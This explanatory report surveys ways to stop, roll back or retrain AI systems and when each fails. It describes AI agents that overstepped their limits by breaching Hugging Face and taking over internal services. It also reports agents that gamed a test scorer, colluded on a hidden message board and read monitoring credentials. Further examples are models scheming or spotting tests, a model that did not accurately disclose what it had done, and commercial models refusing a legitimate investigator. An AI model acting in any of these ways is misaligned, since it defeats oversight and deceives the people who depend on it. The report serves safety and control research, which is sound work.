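# What humans could use to stop or reverse AI, and when each means stops working

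## What makes a lever work, and what are the phases of losing control?

AI systems run on computers that people own, power and connect to networks, so the common response to fears of one escaping human control is that somebody can just switch it off. That is true of most systems in use today. In September 2026, Peter Hall asked Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the policy research institute RAND, about switching AI off in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Vermeer called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" (someone unplugs a cable) and a worldwide one "an almost impossible thing to do".

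The short answer rests on assumptions that hold in the local case but may not in the worldwide one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name three: people notice the danger in time, the AI runs on machines that someone can reach, and stopping it does no more harm than letting it run. Any of these can fail on its own. If people or other programs have already acted on a harmful output, a shutdown prevents further damage but doesn't undo the earlier damage. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, the computer-security professor Nicolas Papernot describes a program that is hard to reach because it copies itself from computer to computer, so defenders would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device. He also expects that stopping AI by cutting off computing power will become harder as more institutions run on AI, because their legitimate work would stop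 too.

A lever is something a person or institution can do that stops, limits or redirects an AI system or its development. Switching a machine off is one example. A developer can also retrain a model, a court can order a company to withdraw it, and a government can withhold chips or electricity, or send soldiers. Banks can freeze accounts, voters can replace a government, and workers can refuse to cooperate. These levers differ greatly in speed and force, and there is no reason to expect them all to stop working at the same time.

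### What there is to stop

A modern AI model is largely a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers over and over until the model does well on examples and tasks. Developers train the largest models in data centers, buildings that house many thousands of specialised chips and supply the electricity and cooling they need. The chips and the time on them are called compute. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, so turning off one building does not necessarily turn off the model. An AI agent is a model with software around it that lets it act in steps. It runs a program or sends a message, takes in the result and picks the next action, often without a person approving each one.

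Loss of control is harder to define. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The term has that meaning from here on.

Other definitions set a lower bar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require that the loss be hard to reverse. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets the bar lower still and, on a plain reading, includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended.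 Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reproduce the bill's text in a review of such definitions.

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its internal models had left its test environment and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. This incident easily meets the senators' definition, but it meets the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition only if regaining control of the model was extremely costly or impossible.

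### Adversaries and accidents

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, considers the two cases in the definition separately. He argues that where regaining control is impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is prevention. Where regaining control is extremely costly, he argues, people need a plan suited to the threat they face.

In adversarial loss of control, an AI system tries to undermine human control. One example is a power-seeking agent produced by a failure of alignment, the effort to make a system's behavior match what people intend. Accidental loss of control happens without any system trying to cause it. Several automated systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a flash crash, or a society might rely on AI for so long that it loses the skills to manage without it.

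Gruetzemacher pairs adversarial cases with escalating measures, modelled on the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. Officials authorise each step deliberately and hold it until they have verified that the threat is gone. At the bottom, they isolate a single system or, at most, a single data center. Further up, they cut networks and deny compute across whole regions, and at the top they shut down power and production. He expects that this last step would harm billions of people through the loss of medicine, food and water. Stopping the system doesn't remove the threat, so if people lift the measures before removing it, they will face the same threat again.

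For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs installed in advance that trip when a measurement passes a limit and that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A breaker should also disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. Gruetzemacher thinks developers and regulators could build such devices now with little political difficulty, while escalating measures need the kind of authorization that governments reserve for national security.

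The reasoning behind the pairing is generally sound, because an adversary adapts to whatever defenders do, whereas a runaway interaction ends once someone breaks the link that feeds it. But one of Gruetzemacher's accidental cases fits badly. What he calls slow capture, the gradual loss of control through growing dependence, takes years and happens inside organisations. A circuit breaker works on things that move too fast or are too tightly linked, and slow capture may never produce the sudden reading that would trip one. Gruetzemacher grants that his two categories overlap, but the slow case still seems to need separate treatment, because the levers fail there in a different order and for different reasons.

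### The eight phases

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control both when people passively cede control and when AI systems actively undermine it. In the fast scenario below, a misaligned system, one whose behavior conflicts with what its developers or users intend, actively undermines control by acting against its operators over hours to months. In the gradual scenario, people passively cede control by handing over work and decisions for years, without any attack.

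| Scenario | Phase | What is the case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Contained | The system runs and acts only on its developer's machines. | During testing, a model alters the records that its developer uses to check it. |
| Fast | Out of scope | The system acts on outside systems without permission but still runs on known machines. | An agent on a company's test server breaks into another company's network. |
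| Fast | Spread | Copies run on machines that the developer does not control. | Copies run on rented servers in five countries. |
| Fast | Entrenched | The system has its own resources and can resist or deter attempts to stop it. | The copies earn money, pay for their own servers and can halt a port if anyone moves against them. |
| Gradual | Adoption | People use AI widely but can drop it at modest cost. | A hospital drafts its letters with AI and could go back to typing them next week. |
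| Gradual | Dependence | Switching AI off would do serious harm. | AI schedules the hospital's operations, and nobody on the staff can still do it by hand. |
| Gradual | Delegation | Those who hold the levers rely on AI to inform and carry out their decisions. | The health ministry relies on AI to judge whether the hospital's system is safe, and to issue any order against it. |
| Gradual | Displacement | Firms and states no longer need most people's work, taxes or consent. | Automated firms supply most of the state's revenue, and a general strike costs it little. |

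This is a working scheme for comparing levers, since no standard one exists. Stix and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three degrees of loss of control: a deviation that people contain fairly easily, a bounded loss that is difficult but possible to contain, and a strict loss that is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Their scale measures an event's severity and duration. Judging a lever also requires knowing where the system is running and who depends on it, so the eight phases track those two things.

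There is less evidence for the later fast phases. The breach at Hugging Face is a real case of a system out of scope. For copies that persist on outside machines, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited only limited laboratory demonstrations. It described a large gap between those and a robust ability to survive, though the relevant skills were improving. The report also concluded, in February 2026, that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. OpenAI's disclosure came five months later, so that conclusion needs to be re-examined, even if one breach does not overturn it.

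How people deploy a system also affects how far along the fast path it could get. An agent with access to cloud computing accounts has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

The gradual scenario, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, begins with people adopting AI for ordinary use, which is already happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools.

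The two scenarios could occur together. A misaligned system might appear in a country that already depends on it, where cutting it off could be technically easy but medically disastrous. Control also doesn't have to disappear everywhere at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) points out that one group can lose control of a situation while another keeps it, and that people can lose control over small matters while keeping it over large ones.

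### Six conditions

Chin and colleagues divide practical control into sensing, deciding and intervening, and observe that it can fail for lack of reaction time or reach. Adding two conditions, on what the system needs and what people would lose by stopping it, gives a test for any lever.

1. Someone notices. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which warning signs matter most, and models may behave differently in tests than in use.
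2. Someone has the authority to act, and the will. Authority can be unclear: IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to stop an AI that is built into business software. As for will, Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs.
3. The lever reaches enough copies. Its reach is the share of running copies, or of the activity, that it actually affects.
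4. It is quick enough. The response time runs from the first harmful act to a confirmed stop, and it includes the time people spend tracing the source and making up their minds.
5. The system still needs what the lever withholds. At the far end lies what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI: systems joined to mines, factories, power plants and robots, which could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Nothing of the kind exists, but a system can stop needing one particular supplier or one particular company's money much earlier than that.
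6. The cost is bearable. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep both its legal authority and its physical access to a system and still find it harder and harder to step in, for want of a workable alternative.

Sienicki and Sienicki also offer a formula for the capacity to intervene, with six factors: whether people can observe the behavior, whether they can locate its source, whether they can isolate it, whether they have the authority to act, how far important functions depend on the system, and what independent fallback exists. They say it is not a calibrated index. The formula leaves out speed, which they discuss separately, and what the system still needs. A test of levers should include both, because some levers are inherently slow and others work only by withholding something the system needs.

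A lever can fail because one condition falls slightly short, even if the others hold. Suppose a software company runs an agent on 1,000 machines, 990 with one large cloud provider and ten with a small host abroad that the company has forgotten to list. The agent starts copying itself, and an engineer notices within the hour. The head of security, who has the authority to stop it, orders a shutdown, and the provider cuts off all 990 machines ten minutes later. The agent cannot run without machines, and the customers can manage for a week without the service. Five conditions hold and reach is 99 percent. But if the ten remaining copies double every day, there will be 1,280 after a week, on machines that nobody has listed.

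How much reach is enough depends on the kind of failure. If the agent had been a faulty program that couldn't copy itself, cutting off the same 99 percent of its machines would have been nearly a complete success. The speed required and the harm caused by a shutdown also vary with the kind of failure. If the agent dispatched a region's ambulances and no human dispatchers remained, the provider could still cut off its 990 machines in ten minutes, but quite possibly nobody would dare to ask for it.

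### The point of no return

A lever can be lost well before anyone sees a catastrophe. In a forum post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who work on AI risk should watch for the point of no return, the day they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly. That day might come years before the usual milestones of AI progress, when no AI holds political power.

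He gives three examples. In the first, a highly capable system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, other groups are about to build their own, and there is too little time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. The first example shows why the phases and the point of no return are separate ideas. The developer can reach every machine the system runs on, so it counts as contained in the table above, but switching it off would not remove the danger because another group would soon have its own.

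Kokotajlo cites in support the philosopher Toby Ord, who compares the situation to climate change, where effects are so delayed that the time to act passes long before the harm. Kokotajlo also concedes that influence might decline over several years rather than disappear in one day. That is probably more accurate for the gradual scenario, where any single date would be an approximation.

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *ai timelines and points of no return*, distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off in theory, but there is no longer enough geopolitical will to do it. According to the post, the soft point is about as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

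A commenter objected that political will comes and goes. A government that doesn't want a ban this year might want one after a disaster in the labor market, so it is odd to speak of a point of no return. The author replied that the soft point of no return is a state so captive to AI that no independent will to govern is left, which is more than a passing lack of interest. The objection still applies in the adoption and dependence phases, when an election or an accident can restore the will to use a lever. It is weaker under delegation, because the officials who would have to change their minds get their information from the AI systems.

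## How quickly can people respond, compared with how quickly AI acts?

Response time consists of five steps: somebody has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to its source, decide what to do, execute the decision and check that the activity has really ended. A lever works only if these five steps together take less time than the system needs to reach the next phase:

*notice + trace + decide + execute + check < time to the next phase*

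Because the left side is a sum, the slowest step matters most. If tracing takes nine days and execution takes ten minutes, doubling the speed of the switch saves only five minutes. Checking belongs in the sum because a shutdown can miss a running copy without anyone noticing. The right side depends on what the system can do and what it is trying to do, and there is not yet a figure from any real incident for the later phases.

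### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

The breach at Hugging Face is the best-documented test of these steps so far. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to do so. It intended the agents to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research. They concluded that the attack was mainly a way to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

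The table draws mostly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date (2026) | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Investigate a security alert, link it to the test and advise that the test need not stop. |
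| July 5–7 | OpenAI's incident responders | Find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it, and allow the tests to resume. |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Detects agents inside its servers and cuts off their network access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
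| July 19 | OpenAI's incident responders | Receive a new alert and begin stopping the test five and a half hours later. |
| July 20 | Both companies | Compare notes and find that they have probably been investigating the same incident. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI | Reports all work with the model family shut down, then finds one more version and shuts it down. |

OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity early. By June 27 its staff had traced it to a particular test, but they decided to let the test run. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, which another team had seen in May, so they treated the takeover of the service as a security fault and fixed it. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier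 response.

At Hugging Face, the agents first extracted secret credentials early on Saturday, July 11. They went from their first foothold to administrator control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT consultancy noze, says that several of Hugging Face's security systems had raised signals, but nobody gave them enough priority to recognize the full attack while it was under way. The last action that investigators recovered was on the afternoon of July 13, about 58 hours after the first theft of credentials and after the security team had cut off network access.

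Part of the difficulty was how many actions the agents took. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of them, most of which led nowhere, according to the company's account as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. On July 11 alone there were 7,677, or more than five a minute. A person who spent one minute on each of the 17,600 would need over seven working weeks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based monitoring system with flagging the intrusion, and AI agents with reconstructing it in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an openly available model on its own machines.

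Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two companies made contact. The response time for a victim protecting its own systems therefore doesn't have to include tracing the source.

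Hugging Face may have been partly lucky, however. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons they could not establish, so the attack was probably already shrinking when Hugging Face cut the connection. Doing so also protected only Hugging Face's own servers, and the agents carried on inside OpenAI for another six days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19, in the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

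The final step, shutdown, was also slow. On July 23 OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family, but six days later they found another version that had been receiving little traffic. If that version had been acting against them, they would not have confirmed a stop until 18 days after the first theft at Hugging Face.

The system never got past the out-of-scope phase. Its copies ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, and nothing in the published reports indicates that the weights left the company. But this is weak evidence about whether people were fast enough, because the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no interest in moving themselves elsewhere. They gained administrator access at two companies before either company fully understood what was happening. A system that used such access to copy itself might have needed much less time than the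 nine days between the first theft and OpenAI's discovery of its own role.

A case in Australia took even longer. OpenAI's AI gained access to a Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, on June 18, 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the Australian government on September 10, 12 weeks after the access. Hugging Face could defend itself because it had its own alarm. An organisation without one depends on the developer to notice and then to pass the news on. Passing it on adds a delay that is absent from the five steps when a single organisation does them all.

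### When people need to know the source

Hugging Face acted on machines it owned. But a government that wants to cut off a foreign data center, impose sanctions or retaliate has to know whom to act against, so its response time also includes the time it takes to trace who is responsible.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. In four runs of the same scenario, they had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They preferred sharply different and incompatible responses depending on whether they believed China, terrorists or a rogue AI had launched the attack, which made rapid attribution a key need. Many also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once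 the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

The exercise is evidence of how people in that role reason, but not of how long a real agency would take to find the source. The July incident provides one figure for that, under favourable conditions. OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. Once the companies exchanged this information, they took one day to make the match, because both wanted to know the answer. A developer that feared prosecution, or a government that suspected its rival of lying, might withhold its half of the evidence.

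Deciding can take longer than tracing if nobody knows who has the authority to shut an agent down. An early post-mortem by security practitioners, described by the training organisation SANS, recommends giving every agent a named human owner and settling in advance who can shut it down. A company that runs its own models can usually carry out the decision easily. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users after an order that gave it 90 minutes (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

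### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main change after the breach shortens the time staff take to notice a problem and decide how to respond. A second AI system now reads models' written reasoning and actions in many of the company's tests and training runs, a method known as chain-of-thought monitoring. When it flags something, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should begin within about an hour of the flag.

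Under the rule, when people are unsure, a test should now stop unless somebody finds enough reason to continue. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. But the staff that day had correctly identified the activity as real, connected it to a test in which models were supposed to attack things, and apparently found it tolerable. A responder could do the same today by classing the activity as expected behavior. How much the rule would have helped depends on whether "false alarm" means that nothing happened or that what happened seemed normal.

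According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the team took an hour to respond, it would still have had at least 23 hours before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but it comes from a test in hindsight, and OpenAI studied this incident to improve the monitor's ability to catch such behavior. METR and Redwood did not verify the claims in OpenAI's report. The page would also have been the fourth warning, and the first three did not permanently stop the tests.

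Monitors elsewhere have a mixed record. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a trial in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight attacks every time. If nobody notices an attack, the first term in the sum is indefinitely long, so speeding up the other steps doesn't help.

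Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to happen without any human decision. It is also working on an intermediate system that ends a test if the on-call staff do not answer.

### What automatic halts changed in financial markets

Stock markets have already crashed too fast for a committee to meet and agree on a response. In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes dropped 5 to 6 percent in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. A joint report by the US market regulators that September found that one firm's automated program had begun selling a very large number of futures contracts when traders were already nervous, and that fast trading programs then passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. The fall in the futures market ended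 when an automatic device at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, which gave other buyers time to come in.

Shares in individual companies had no equivalent pause, and some sold for a cent. Within weeks regulators introduced a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. They later replaced it with limits on how far a price may move. They also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10 percent fall to 7 percent. Falls in March 2020 triggered the market-wide halt on four days, stopping trading for 15 minutes each time.

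Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, because a technician had failed to install new code on one of eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's later order against the firm, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails pointing to the error before the market opened, but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. Once the losses began, employees acted quickly but misjudged the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth. Knight had no automatic limit on its total orders, which would have helped even if nobody understood the fault.

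The exchange-wide pauses for individual stocks already existed that morning, but they did not prevent Knight's losses because they react to prices, and the damage was building up in the firm's own accounts. A circuit breaker protects only against what it measures. For markets the right measure is fairly obvious, and every trade on an exchange passes through computers that can refuse it. AI developers have no single number like a price to watch, and they can block a system's actions in this way only while it runs on their machines.

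### False alarms and misuse

An automatic stop acts just as quickly when it is wrong. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewing those 50 false alarms, at half an hour each, would take 25 hours of staff time every day. People who spend their shifts dismissing false alarms also tend to start dismissing real ones more quickly.

The disruption from each alarm depends heavily on how much it stops. Pausing a single agent for half an hour disrupts almost nothing, so a developer can do it on weak evidence. Halting every experiment in the company needs better evidence, and halting a service that hospitals rely on needs better evidence still. Some commercial tools already let users choose how much to stop. According to Axios, a kill switch sold by the software company MuleSoft can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire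 account.

Halts can also cause the behavior they are supposed to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt and dropped it after four trading days, because investors had rushed to sell before it tripped. People or AI systems that learn the threshold for an AI halt could stay just below it or trip it on purpose. A competitor or a hostile state might fake the signs of a runaway system to shut down a rival's service, and this becomes easier as the stop becomes easier to trigger. A more direct risk, raised by the agents' theft of monitoring credentials on July 19, is that a system could tamper with its own alarm. An automatic stop should therefore run on separate machines, under credentials the monitored system cannot reach.

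Perez illustrates both kinds of error with the red stop button beside an escalator. Anyone can press it, so someone may press it without cause and injure the riders. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders passed the button for more than twenty minutes without pressing it while a man lay caught in the steps, and he later died. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, they found no stop. When the systems acted on their own, it was mostly the technical means of stopping them that was missing. The classification depends on the models' judgment, but it roughly suggests that missing stops are currently a more common problem than excessive ones.

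For a contained system, automatic stops look clearly worth their false alarms, since the developer owns every machine and loses some research time if a pause is mistaken. They can still work on a system that is out of scope if it runs where the developer can reach it. The July incident supports this, because people had days of warning and still acted late. Once copies have spread, no single automatic stop covers them all, and the response is only as fast as the slowest owner of an infected machine. An entrenched system may be able to disable the automatic stop or punish people for using it. The only support for the claims about those last two phases comes from arguments and RAND's exercise.

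In the gradual scenario, speed matters less until people become dependent on AI. At that point, a false alarm that trips the breaker could do more harm than the fault the breaker guards against, so operators would have good reason to switch it off. Under delegation, the steps might become faster as AI takes over noticing and tracing. Both investigations of the July attack already relied on AI. Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable, and people who work this way can act in time and still be unable to check the findings they acted on.

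## Can developers retrain, roll back or withdraw a misaligned model?

Once people have noticed a fault and traced it to a particular model, the developer is usually best placed to act. Most people use the leading models by sending requests to machines that the developer owns or rents, so a change there reaches them all at once. The developer has four technical options, from mildest to most severe: restricting what the model may do, returning users to an earlier version, retraining the model, or withdrawing it and deleting its weights.

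| Lever | What it changes | Rough time | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The model's instructions, tools and network access, and who may use it | Minutes to hours | The weights, and so everything the model is able to do |
| Rollback | Which version answers users | About a day for a service as large as ChatGPT | Any fault that the earlier version shares |
| Retraining | The weights themselves | Days in experiments, weeks or more for a public release | Faults that nobody tests for, and copies elsewhere |
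| Withdrawal and deletion | Whether the developer runs the model, and whether it still has the file | Minutes to hours to withdraw, longer to find and delete every copy | Copies elsewhere, and the data and methods for training it again |

### Restriction and rollback

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, and it added monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. Later that autumn, OpenAI ended a pause in training its most capable systems, but only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

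Developers can lift a restriction as quickly as they can impose it. OpenAI believes, based on tests run afterwards, that leaving all its usual safeguards on would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, the same model weights were harmless or harmful depending on settings that staff could switch off.

A rollback replaces the current weights with an older set that the developer has saved. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because an update had made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them even when this fed their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday and watched the responses over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that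 night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. They began the rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours over it to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version first, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, April 29.

The episode lasted five days, and the rollback took only one. OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner, because some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, so the company released it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement. The trial was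 unlikely to expose the problem because it also measured what users liked.

GPT-4o was easy to roll back because OpenAI still had an older version without the problem, and users could switch to it without losing much. A rollback doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault, which is likely when the fault arose early in training. A company that deletes old versions to prevent theft can no longer roll back to them.

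### Evidence that retraining works

Developers retrain a model by adjusting its weights further with new examples or rewards, while trying to keep what it already does well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and assigned five agents to each. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score.

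For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*share closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)*

A model that rises from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method therefore scored zero overall if it left any one test unimproved. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

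The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on another test the agents had not known about, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same tests. Each had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was inflated by being the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford to try far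 more fixes with agents than its staff could test by hand.

In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The trial suggests that a developer could reduce a known, measurable fault within days. It doesn't show that 60 hours could replace the usual process, because the score covers only the ten failures and the early version had already received some alignment training.

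The requirement that a fault be known and measurable is hard to meet. When agents worked to improve results on a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests, and for a fault with no test they would have had no results to improve. Rare faults are especially easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about 1,000 cases daily. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for several days, so each attempted fix could take days to check.

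### When models recognise the test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an attempt to train models not to scheme, that is, not to pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, across more than 180 test situations unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

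In a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI warns that the two measures are not directly comparable and doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. One possible reason is that the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested. A model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted such thoughts.

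Training could lower the measured rate of covert action just by teaching a model to recognise tests. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in five, the measured rate is 8 percent. If training then teaches it to recognise nine tests in ten, the measured rate drops to 1 percent, although its behavior in real use hasn't changed. The true effect of the anti-scheming training is probably somewhere between no change and a complete cure, but the headline rates can't show where.

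*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes the wider danger that research by AI agents could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents spot, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. A developer would then be confident that a misaligned model was aligned. This is worse than a fix that visibly fails, because a developer that knows about the failure can still hold the model back.

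### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, which suggested that OpenAI had fixed the fault. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tested for much the same fault, it found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation.

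In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did worse than its predecessor on the company's own tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking the user, and in some cases used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

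The same model had become less likely to give up early on difficult tasks, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". An agent that keeps looking for ways past an obstacle will more often find one it isn't supposed to use, so training against one fault can worsen the other. Jain described the balance as difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6. The company had therefore withheld the release but kept the weights and continued working with them.

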